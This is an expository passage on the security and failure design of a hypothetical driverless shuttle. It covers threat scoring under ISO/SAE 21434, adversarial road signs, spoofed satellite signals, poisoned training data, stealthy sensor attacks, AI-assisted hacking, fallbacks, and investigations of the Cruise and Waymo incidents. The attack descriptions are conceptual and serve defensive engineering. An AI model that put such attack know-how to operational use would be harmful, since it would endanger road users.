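People who rely on an automated system tend to stop watching it, as the operator of the Uber car in Tempe did. Some go further and deliberately get around the system that monitors them. In 2021 engineers at the American testing organisation Consumer Reports defeated the sensor that checks for a driver's hands and got a Tesla to drive on a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, because the US road-safety regulator thought the existing controls might not prevent misuse. The shuttle has no driver,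 but a remote operator approves its requests to drive on after a stop. An operator who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may begin to approve them without looking at the picture.

An owner can do harm with a system that works perfectly. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from small commercial drones. These drones hover steadily, which makes them safe for photographers to use but also made them useful as weapons.

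Owners also tamper with their own machines. Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that engineers easily overlook the owner as an attacker, because vehicle security analysis rates harm to road users and an owner seems to put only himself at risk. But disabling a speed limiter or safety monitor endangers other people, and an owner has unlimited time with the vehicle and can buy spare units to practise on. A company owns the shuttles and runs them to a timetable, so a manager whose service is late may want to raise the 10 km/h limit at bus stops.

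Bystanders can disrupt an autonomous vehicle without any technical knowledge. In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A cautiously designed car should stop when something unexpected blocks it, and the protesters exploited that caution. Teenagers on the shuttle's route will soon learn that it brakes for anyone who steps out in front of it, and one such prank a day would cause 365 emergency stops a year.

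Outside attackers may be far from the system they attack. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

Attackers can interfere with a learned system at several points, and ordinary testing may miss each kind of interference for its own reason.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Why ordinary tests may miss it |
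|---|---|---|
| Altered signs | The scene, for example with marks on a road sign that a person would ignore | The test images contain no such marks |
| False sensor signals | What a sensor receives, such as the satellite signal that gives the shuttle's position | The sensor works as specified and reports a false value |
| Poisoned training data | Some of the examples from which a component learns | The component errs only when it meets a pattern that the attacker chose |
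| Compromised updates | The software that a vehicle receives in service | The testers approved a different version |

### Analysing a threat to the shuttle

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025) requires a manufacturer to show that it has dealt with security threats before it can sell a vehicle type in countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its security management. It must also exhaustively assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its protections before approval, monitor vehicles in service and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority tests a sample of the protections, focusing on the high risks.

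The regulation's annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including false satellite-positioning messages, compromised updates and abuse of access by staff. It does not list altered road signs or poisoned training data. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so the makers of a learned detector have to add those two threats themselves.

According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority, the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The standard's procedure is called threat analysis and risk assessment. For a false position signal, it might run as follows:

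1. **Asset.** The asset is the shuttle's estimate of its own position. The guard uses it to keep the shuttle on its route and to hold it to 10 km/h beside mapped bus stops.
2. **Threat scenario.** An attacker transmits a false satellite signal. The guard places the shuttle on an empty stretch of road and lets it pass a crowded stop at 25 km/h.
3. **Impact.** Engineers rate the harm to safety, finances, operations and privacy on a scale from negligible to severe. At 25 km/h the shuttle could kill somebody, so the safety impact is severe.
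4. **Attack feasibility.** Engineers work out the steps an attacker would have to take and score how demanding they are.
5. **Risk value.** A table combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
6. **Treatment.** The manufacturer avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it (with an insurer, for example) or accepts it.

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for the fourth step. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou reproduce the scale, on which a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The shuttle's engineers might score the false signal like this:

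| Factor | The attacker starts from nothing | Somebody has published the method | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the shuttle | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity for access | Easy, from the street: 1 | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
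| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 31, very low | 9, high | 27, very low |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The attack is the same in the first two columns, but its risk value rises from 2 to 5, the top of the scale that *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes. Breier and Hou found the same instability when they scored four attacks on vehicle electronics. One attack received all four possible ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether the method had already been published. They recommend scoring each attack as if the attacker were copying a known method, because a vehicle may stay in service for well over a decade and attack procedures become public in that time.

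The two simpler methods give any attack that needs physical access a very low rating, so an open maintenance port scores the same as a well-protected one.

To reduce the risk, the engineers could have the shuttle also estimate its position from its wheel rotation and the distance since the last stop. The 10 km/h limit would apply if either estimate placed the shuttle near a bus stop. An attacker would then have to falsify both estimates, and tampering with the wheel sensors would require access to the shuttle, which is kept in a locked depot overnight. The last column of the table shows the result. A dishonest mechanic would have easier access, scored at 4 points instead of 10, which lowers the total to 21 and raises the risk value to 3.

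These scores are valid only if the second estimate is hard to deceive, and somebody has to test whether it is. Breier and Hou do not count an attack step on electronic hardware as resistant until the required evidence exists, and the same rule would suit the wheel sensors. The false satellite signal alone is still easy to produce, but it would now only slow the service down. On the example scale in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), a moderate impact with high feasibility has a risk value of 3.

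### How AI changes the feasibility ratings

Three of the five factors (time, expertise and knowledge) describe what an attacker has to work out, and AI became much better at this kind of work in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Mythos 5 followed in June and was modestly better.

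The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but the organisations were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Other tests are relevant to individual factors. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks that would take professionals days. Anthropic reported that the model could develop attacks on closed-source programs. Manufacturers therefore now have less reason to score knowledge of a vehicle as restricted on the grounds that its code is unpublished.

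The scoring scale magnifies these gains. For example, an attacker needs only an ordinary computer and an internet connection to reach the server through which remote operators send commands to the shuttles, so access and equipment add no points. If the attack takes an expert up to six months and requires restricted knowledge, the total is 26, which rates as very low feasibility. If AI cuts the time to a month and changes nothing else, the total drops to 13, which rates as high. The rating skips two levels because six months adds 17 points, while one month adds only 4. For a severe impact, the risk value rises from 2 to 5.

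Physical barriers set a minimum score. Even if AI reduced the scores for time, expertise and knowledge to zero, the attack on both of the shuttle's position estimates would still score 14 for access and equipment, which is medium. This is a reason to prefer protections that force an attacker to come to the vehicle, although the remaining risk value of 4 would call for more treatment.

The benchmarks mostly use web browsers, web applications and operating systems, and none of this evidence comes from vehicle controllers. One benchmark does include the Linux kernel, which many vehicle computers run. AutoPro's *AI ngày càng giỏi, ô tô càng dễ bị hack* (2026) reports that Japan's carmakers' association warned in September that the most advanced models greatly increase the threat to vehicles. The association was still discussing countermeasures.

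Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that some experts think established security controls can largely contain the danger. Auto-ISAC's *Automotive Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) announces a talk that will argue both that AI changes the threat fundamentally and that the old principles still apply. The two positions are compatible for the shuttle. Its engineers would choose the same kinds of protection as before, but they should rescore every software attack and distrust any low rating that depends on the attacker needing months.

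Defenders can also use language models to anticipate attacks. *GARAGE* (2026) tested eight models on four real attacks on vehicles, after removing all direct knowledge of each attack from the material supplied to them. The commercial models scored an average of 59 out of 100 at reconstructing valid attack paths. They did worst on the stages that depend on a particular system's internal workings, so the study leaves it to human experts to judge feasibility. A model can still help a small manufacturer draft a list of threats that its own staff might miss.

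### Physical attacks on learned perception

Researchers have shown since 2017, mainly on academic models, that printed stickers or posters can make a neural network overlook a road sign or report one that is not there. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the published hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and the overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the attacks that did work succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars.

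One likely reason for the low average is that the cars store each detected sign until they have passed its position. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent detection for as long as the sign is detectable, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

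Suppose the shuttle has nine independent frames in which to read a sign. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames would hide it in all nine only 39% of the time. A false sign that the network accepts in just 10% of frames would be accepted at least once 61% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so hiding a sign is easier than this calculation implies, and getting a false one accepted is harder. A designer who adds memory as a protection should still check what a remembered false sign could make the vehicle do. A false stop sign would delay the shuttle by a minute, while a false 50 km/h sign should have no effect on a vehicle whose top speed is 25 km/h.

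The results are reassuring about casual attackers with a printer and a published method. They are less informative about determined attackers, because Wang and colleagues prepared each attack on a publicly available network and then tried it on cars whose software they could not inspect. An attacker who bought the same model of car could keep testing until something worked. The study's success rates for signs also do not carry over to the detection of people, where the shuttle cannot correct a miss once it has passed the person. Researchers can mathematically prove limited robustness properties of some networks, but the best protection for the shuttle is to depend on signs as little as possible. It runs on a fixed route, so its speed limits can come from a map.

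### Controls and their costs

No single control covers every kind of misuse, and each one takes something away from legitimate users.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interfaces | Attacks through apps, sockets and radio links that the shuttle does not have | Fewer services for passengers and slower access for technicians |
| Signed updates | Software from anybody who lacks the maker's secret key | Careful management of keys; a lost key can block an urgent repair |
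| Plausibility checks across sensors | A false signal to one sensor | Unnecessary slowing when honest sensors disagree |
| Geofencing | Careless flights near airports, and shuttles sent off their route | Lawful uses, such as a rescue flight inside a forbidden zone |
| User monitoring | Inattention by drivers and remote operators | Privacy, and irritation that leads users to defeat it |
| Use logs | Little at the time, though they deter staff who know that someone reads them | Storage and privacy; intruders may try to alter them |
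| Power to suspend the fleet | The spread of an attack from one shuttle to the rest | Stranded passengers, and a tempting target |

Narrowing a system's interfaces is probably the best-value defence against attack. More than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from outside apps, websites and cloud services, according to research described by McRae (2026) in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on vehicle electronics and found that seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, while only four attacked the encryption. A manufacturer may therefore gain more by closing the ports its engineers used during development than by buying stronger encryption. Manufacturers cannot rely on newer network technology instead. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in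 Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven new flaws in the standards that will connect the computers inside future cars. The core rules of the new standard also retain every known weakness of the older versions.

A signature proves where an update came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the update works properly. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 file would have passed an origin check because it came from CrowdStrike. The shuttle's operator should therefore send each update to one or two vehicles before the other 18, which also limits the damage if someone steals the signing key.

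Plausibility checks can fail against a patient attacker. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes a simulation in which an attacker who could already alter messages inside a small electric car pushed it 1.25 metres sideways while it was travelling at 20 km/h. The car left its lane and stayed outside for about nine seconds. Seven monitors, five of them built with machine learning, checked the data for anomalies. They raised an alarm in at most 2.4% of samples during the attack, compared with 1% in normal driving and 66% to 100% during cruder attacks. The attacker needed no inside knowledge of the design. This lowered the attack's score by 13 points, on a scale where lower scores mean easier attacks, and raised its feasibility rating from low to high.

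The simulated car had only one measurement of its position in the lane, so the monitors could check whether the values looked normal but not compare them with a second measurement. The shuttle's wheel sensors would supply one. Engineers should still test such a comparison against gradual deception as well as sudden jumps, because any check has to tolerate some disagreement between measurements even when there is no attack. Ud din and Ahmed also found that the usual scoring gave their attack and four cruder ones the same risk value, although the monitors easily caught the cruder ones. They propose including the measured chance of detection in the risk value.

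Geofencing prevents violations by people who would obey the rule if they remembered it. A skilled owner can remove the geofence or build a drone without one, and for years geofences also frustrated firefighters and other lawful users who had to apply for exemptions. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped blocking flights in restricted zones in the United States and began warning pilots instead. An enforced geofence is easier to justify for the shuttle because nobody has a legitimate reason to drive it off its route with passengers aboard.

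Monitoring can work well for remote operators if it tests their decisions rather than filming their faces. The company could mix staged requests in with the real ones, some showing a dummy in front of the bumper, and count how often operators approve them. If one request in every hundred is staged, an operator who handles 50 a day would see one about every two days. Approving a staged request must never release a real shuttle, and staff should know that the tests take place.

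### When safety and security conflict

A passenger who sees smoke needs to be able to stop the shuttle at once, without a password, which means a bored passenger can stop it too. If the stop button triggered the 3 m/s² emergency stop, each prank would endanger everyone standing. At 2.4 m/s², the European limit for ordinary braking with standing passengers, the shuttle stops from top speed in 10 metres, only two more than in an emergency stop. The button can therefore stay available to everyone if it triggers the gentler stop, while the obstacle radar can still trigger the emergency stop.

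The power to suspend the fleet raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. One person should be able to suspend the service, but two should have to approve its return. Requiring two people to approve a suspension would prevent one dishonest or deceived employee from stranding the whole town. But if the second approval took two minutes, the 20 shuttles would together have to brake for an average of 0.7 people in that time, possibly while an attacker controlled the brakes. Letting one person suspend the service means the operator must accept more false suspensions. The suspension should also bring the shuttles to a safe place gradually, so that an attacker who gains the power to suspend them cannot make every vehicle brake hard at once.

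Safety equipment does not automatically resist attack. Some safety computers run the same calculation on two processor cores and compare the results. This catches random faults, which seldom affect both cores in the same way. Breier and Hou cite work in which researchers deliberately disrupted computers of this kind that held the highest automotive safety rating. Engineers should not count a certified computer in the safety case as a security control without separate evidence that it resists attack.

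Security can also conflict with repair. Locked software keeps intruders out, but AutoPro reports concern in Canada that it also hampers independent garages. A shuttle may be secure and still be a hazard if the town's own mechanics cannot diagnose a brake fault. Separate keys for reading fault codes and for changing software would give the mechanics most of what they need.

Updates cause the hardest conflict between security and safety. Epoch AI expects that manufacturers will have to repair flaws much faster if AI models as capable as the Mythos family become widely available. But safety engineers want time to verify each change, and UNECE's regulation requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's security performance. Suppose a flaw in the shuttle's radio software becomes public and a full verification of the repair takes six weeks. The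 engineers can install the repair untested, run the shuttle for six weeks with a known flaw, or withdraw the service.

They have a better choice only if they designed for it. If the radio software runs on its own computer and can send the shuttle only a few simple commands, a repair to that software cannot alter the detector or the brakes, and the engineers need to verify only the separation and the radio. The shuttle should also be able to run for a few weeks with the radio's more dangerous functions switched off, such as the remote order to drive on. An attendant would then have to ride on each shuttle to restart it, which is expensive for a fleet of 20 but cheaper than six weeks without a service.

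## Designing for failures and accidents

Guards and security controls make failures rarer, but engineers still have to specify what the shuttle does after one occurs. It should detect the failure and keep operating with reduced abilities if it can do so safely. Otherwise, it needs a fallback meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition, the stable state with the lowest achievable risk. After an accident, people have to provide help, investigate what happened and correct the cause.

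Regulators are beginning to ask for this specification. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal to amend the United Nations' rules on automated driving. Under the proposal, manufacturers would describe how a vehicle responds to failures, whether by using a fallback, relying on redundant or diverse systems, or removing some automated functions.

### Detecting a failure and carrying on

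A camera that loses power is easy to detect because the images stop. A frozen camera is more dangerous because it may keep sending its last image of an empty road. Each image should carry a number and a time from the camera so the shuttle's computer can recognise repeats. If the computer registers a failure after three missing or repeated images, the shuttle travels 2.1 metres at top speed before it reacts. Waiting for ten images would prevent some false alarms, but the shuttle would travel 6.9 metres.

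Engineers then decide what the shuttle may still do:

| Failure | Degraded operation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The camera freezes | Crawl at 5 km/h, using the obstacle radar | Stop at the next safe place |
| The satellite position is lost | Use wheel rotation and mapped kerbs, at no more than 10 km/h | Stop when the estimated error exceeds one metre |
| The link to the remote operator fails | Continue to the next bus stop | Do not leave the stop until the link returns |
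| Half the braking force is lost | Slow to 18 km/h, then to a crawl near people | Return to the depot empty |

The 18 km/h limit comes from the stopping distance. With its braking halved to 1.5 m/s², the shuttle would need 19.5 metres to stop from top speed, but at 18 km/h it still stops within its usual 11.5 metres.

Degraded operation also needs a time limit, because the shuttle has less protection against another failure. If the radar fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a five-minute crawl to safety is about one in 120,000. If the operator let the shuttle finish an eleven-hour day without its camera, the chance would be about one in 900.

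### Where it is safe to stop

Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" need not minimize risk in any objective sense. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pressed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as able to handle its own fallback. Recent UN drafts use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".

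Two deaths in October 2025 show how dangerous a car stopped on a highway can be. In Florida, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate at about 9:25 p.m. when a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. In Arizona, a pickup truck hit another stationary 2020 Model 3 at about 3 a.m., and the Tesla's driver died. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched that crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA too.

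In both reports, Tesla listed the car's speed as zero and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Electrek itself inferred the matches from details such as the place, the car and the time, though for Florida the times agree to within minutes.

Nobody outside Tesla has established why either car stopped. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla, citing commercial confidentiality, withheld from both public reports its description of the crash, the car's software version, and whether the car was inside the area where the system is meant to operate. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Teslas, or the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car still. Listing the system as "engaged" doesn't prove that it stopped the car, because the reporting rule covers any system that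 was active within 30 seconds of impact.

Whatever its cause, an immediate stop may be reasonable on a town street but lethal on a motorway, where following traffic needs much more distance to stop. A lorry driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 45 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 140 metres from 65 mph.

The shuttle has an advantage because its engineers can survey the whole route in advance. If they mark a safe stopping place every 200 metres, a shuttle moving at 5 km/h will reach one in less than two and a half minutes. They can also mark places where it should stop only to avoid hitting something, such as junctions and the exit of the fire station. A shuttle that can no longer sense what is in front of it should still stop at once, wherever it is, while turning on its hazard lights and calling the operator.

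### Systems that cannot simply stop

A drone falls if it switches off its motors, so it needs another fallback. The inspection drone in the mine can retrace its path and land, but only if it has kept enough power. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second and is 600 metres from its landing place. It needs one minute to return in still air, but two against a wind of 5 metres per second. Engineers therefore have to reserve enough power for the return and make the drone turn back before it uses that reserve. They also need a last resort for when the drone cannot return, such as a controlled descent onto ground they have checked is empty.

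Airlines plan the same way. A twin-engined airliner on an ocean route must stay within a set flying time, often three hours, of an airport it could reach on one engine. When automation disconnects in flight, the pilots have to take over, and this can go badly. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected when the pilots' own instruments were least reliable. The pilots did not understand what was happening and stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

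A medical device may face the same problem. The sepsis software described earlier only recommends doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. If a later version controlled the pump and lost its blood-pressure signal, stopping the drug could make the patient's pressure collapse within minutes, while continuing to adjust the dose would be guesswork. A safer fallback is to hold the last dose a clinician approved, sound an alarm and hand control back to a clinician.

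The design has to cover the time until somebody arrives. If a nurse may take five minutes, the held dose must be acceptable for at least that long, and the alarm should go to a second person if nobody responds in the first minute. The screen should show the current dose, the last trustworthy pressure reading and what has failed. The device should wait for the nurse to confirm that they have taken over, because an alarm can sound without anyone hearing it.

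### After a collision

A collision can turn a sensible fallback into a cause of injury. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the events from a report that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
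|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the taxi's lane as it accelerates towards her from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders steering and braking |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software wrongly identifies a side impact |
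| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while it is still moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

She survived with severe injuries. The taxi was leaving the traffic lane to reach a minimal risk condition, which would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. Its lidar had a poor view of the area close to the bodywork, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The taxi stopped early only because its wheels were slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

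The commissioned report found no hardware or software failure, but it identified a mapping error that contributed to the taxi's decision to move. Most of the problems were design weaknesses of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Parts of the report are heavily redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that it presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

The taxi stopped for a twentieth of a second before moving again, which is the most useful figure in the table. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, so even a ten-second wait would have given them a chance to look for the woman. Koopman thinks that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to clear the road quickly. He argues that a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under it, is clear.

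The shuttle should therefore keep its brakes on after any contact that might involve a person. Its operator should call the emergency services at once. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did so, and a bystander called about two minutes after the crash. Only someone who can see all around and beneath the shuttle should be able to release the brakes. If the cameras cannot show the space underneath, that person has to be at the scene. The rule needs an exception for a greater danger, such as a fire next to the shuttle, but a person should decide when it applies.

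This caution takes up little service time. If each shuttle registered one unexplained bump every 100 hours, the fleet would make 800 such stops a year. At two minutes each, they would take about 27 of the fleet's 80,000 hours of service. Bumps that required a visit would take longer, so the engineers have a good reason to fit a camera that covers the space under the shuttle.

### When the helpers fail too

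Remote help is a fallback, but the event that makes a vehicle need help may also cut off or overload the people who provide it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis blocked some streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog.

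Outsiders suspected other causes. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) thought a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from their remote helpers. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

A filing by Waymo (2026) to California's public utilities regulator allows a partial check. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

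SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It seems to have confused stops with vehicles when it said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since Waymo had only 829 in the area. SFCTA also described harm that Waymo's filing omitted. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo mentioned only two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars.

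An overloaded help desk is a plausible explanation. A high proportion of the cars eventually drove on, which would be harder to explain if they had lost contact all evening. The city's emergency staff also had trouble getting through, calling Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spending 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But outsiders cannot confirm the explanation. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had for its fleet or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Its count of stops also includes some with ordinary causes, such as congestion.

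The same arithmetic applies to the shuttles. On a normal day, one remote operator handles 50 requests of two minutes each, which take up about 15% of an eleven-hour shift. Suppose that during a power cut each shuttle needs confirmation after every six minutes of driving. The 20 shuttles would soon be queuing for an operator who can answer only 30 requests an hour. Each shuttle would then drive for six minutes and stand still for about 34, probably at a junction.

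Doubling the number of operators would cut the wait to about 14 minutes, which is still far too long. A better design reduces the need for help. The shuttles could have a rule for dark signals that requires no confirmation, or the operator could send them all to the nearest safe stopping places with a single command while the radio link still works. Each shuttle also needs a fallback that it can complete without the link, since a long enough power cut could disable the radio masts.

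### What investigators need from the record

Investigators can find the cause of a failure only if they can reconstruct what the system received, what it computed and what it did. For the shuttle, a useful record would contain the following:

| Record | Contents | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images, radar returns, wheel speeds | Could the sensors detect the person? |
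| Internal estimates | The object list, predicted paths and the shuttle's estimate of its own position | Did the software lose the person or misjudge where they were going? |
| Software version | The version of every program, neural network and map | Which other shuttles have the same fault? |
| Guard actions | Every alarm, braking command and override | Did the guard act in time? |
| Remote commands | Each request, the pictures the operator saw, the reply and its delay | What could the operator have known? |
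| Synchronised time | One clock for the shuttle and the control room | In what order did things happen? |

Clock synchronization is easy to neglect. Suppose the guard stops the shuttle and, 0.2 seconds later, a remote operator orders it to drive on. If their clocks differ by half a second, the record may show the order before the stop. The operator would then seem to have approved a routine departure when they had overridden the guard.

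Most cars already have an event data recorder, which typically stores about five seconds of speed, braking and similar data before a crash. It was meant for crashes between human drivers and does not record what a learned component detected. If a Tesla had been stationary for a minute before a crash, five seconds of data would also not show why it had stopped. The data can also be hard to access. For an early crash between a Tesla on Autopilot and a lorry, NHTSA (2018) found that no commercially available tool could read the car's recorder, so investigators relied on data that Tesla supplied.

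An accident may also fail to trigger the recorder. Many recorders save their data when the vehicle's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a three-tonne shuttle hit a 75-kilogram person at 25 km/h, the impact would slow it by only about 0.6 km/h. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) reports a related problem in lorries and buses, where sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash, and recommends including a trigger based on a detected collision.

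The UN's new regulation on automated driving requires a separate data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* recommends that the system record when the automation switches on or off, leaves its operating conditions or begins a fallback. The system should also store a continuous series of vehicle movements and sensor information around an event such as a collision. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of a parallel UN text, manufacturers would have to provide the data in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret them. That would remove the difficulty NHTSA had with the early Tesla.

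The June proposal to amend the UN rules would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, measured from the taxi's impact, this would have captured most of the dragging but missed its last 1.8 seconds and the moment the woman stepped into the road. The UN system would not help with the two Teslas, because it applies to automated driving, not driver assistance.

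CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) reports suppliers' objection that storing too much data would raise costs and complicate vehicles. For the shuttles, the cost depends mainly on the images. At 200 kilobytes each, they would fill about 79 gigabytes per shuttle per day, while the object list, guard actions and commands might need only 0.8 gigabytes. The operator can therefore keep the smaller records for a month and save images only from a minute before each event until five minutes after it. A long unexplained stop should count as an event, even without a collision.

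GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that in February the UN's experts had not settled whether storage must survive a fire, or how far the new system should overlap with existing recorders. The shuttle's operator can reduce the risk of losing data in a fire by sending a copy of the smaller records to the control room as they are made.

### Reporting and independent investigation

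An incident report helps a regulator only if it includes the important facts. By the time Cruise met officials on 3 October 2023, more than 100 of its employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise left this out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA. California's vehicle regulator says Cruise did not tell it either, and suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Cruise disclosed the dragging to NHTSA in its 30-day report on 2 November and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive later resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

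Companies withhold facts partly because they fear lawsuits. Aviation deals with this by investigating causes separately from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, nobody can use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Staff can then admit mistakes with less fear, and investigators can ask why a mistake was easy to make.

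The report on Cruise is an example of an investigation that put legal questions first. The law firm that led it focused on who knew what and whether Cruise had complied with the rules, and left safety engineering out of scope. Koopman had to derive the engineering lessons himself from what the report happened to contain.

Investigators in a no-blame system can keep interviews and their own analysis out of court while everyone with a legitimate claim gets the raw record. This separation addresses two serious objections to no-blame investigation: an injured person may have to prove fault to get compensation, and manufacturers would have less reason to spend money on safety if a confidential investigation could shield them from liability. TRL, a British transport research organisation, lists among the stored data whether the automated system was in control and whether it had asked a person to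 take over. Insurers need these facts as much as investigators do. No protection should cover anyone who destroys or conceals evidence.

Trade secrecy claims should be divided in a similar way. A competitor could learn a lot from a manufacturer's source code or training data, but very little from knowing which software version a car was running or whether it was outside its operating conditions. Tesla redacts both of these facts, and its case for withholding them is weak. Crash narratives are harder to judge because a detailed one might reveal how the software works. An independent investigator can read the full version in confidence and publish the findings. This may also help the manufacturer, since a finding like the one reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) would be less credible if it came only from Tesla.

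### Correcting the cause

A manufacturer can often correct a driverless vehicle by sending it new software. In the United States, the manufacturer must still treat an update that repairs a safety defect as a recall, which puts the defect and the remedy on public record. It may also have to restrict the service until the repair is ready. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

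After a failure like the power cut, a correction has to cover the company's support operations as well as its cars. Within days, Waymo announced an update that would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By the end of January it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars would request help less often. In March it also described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems.

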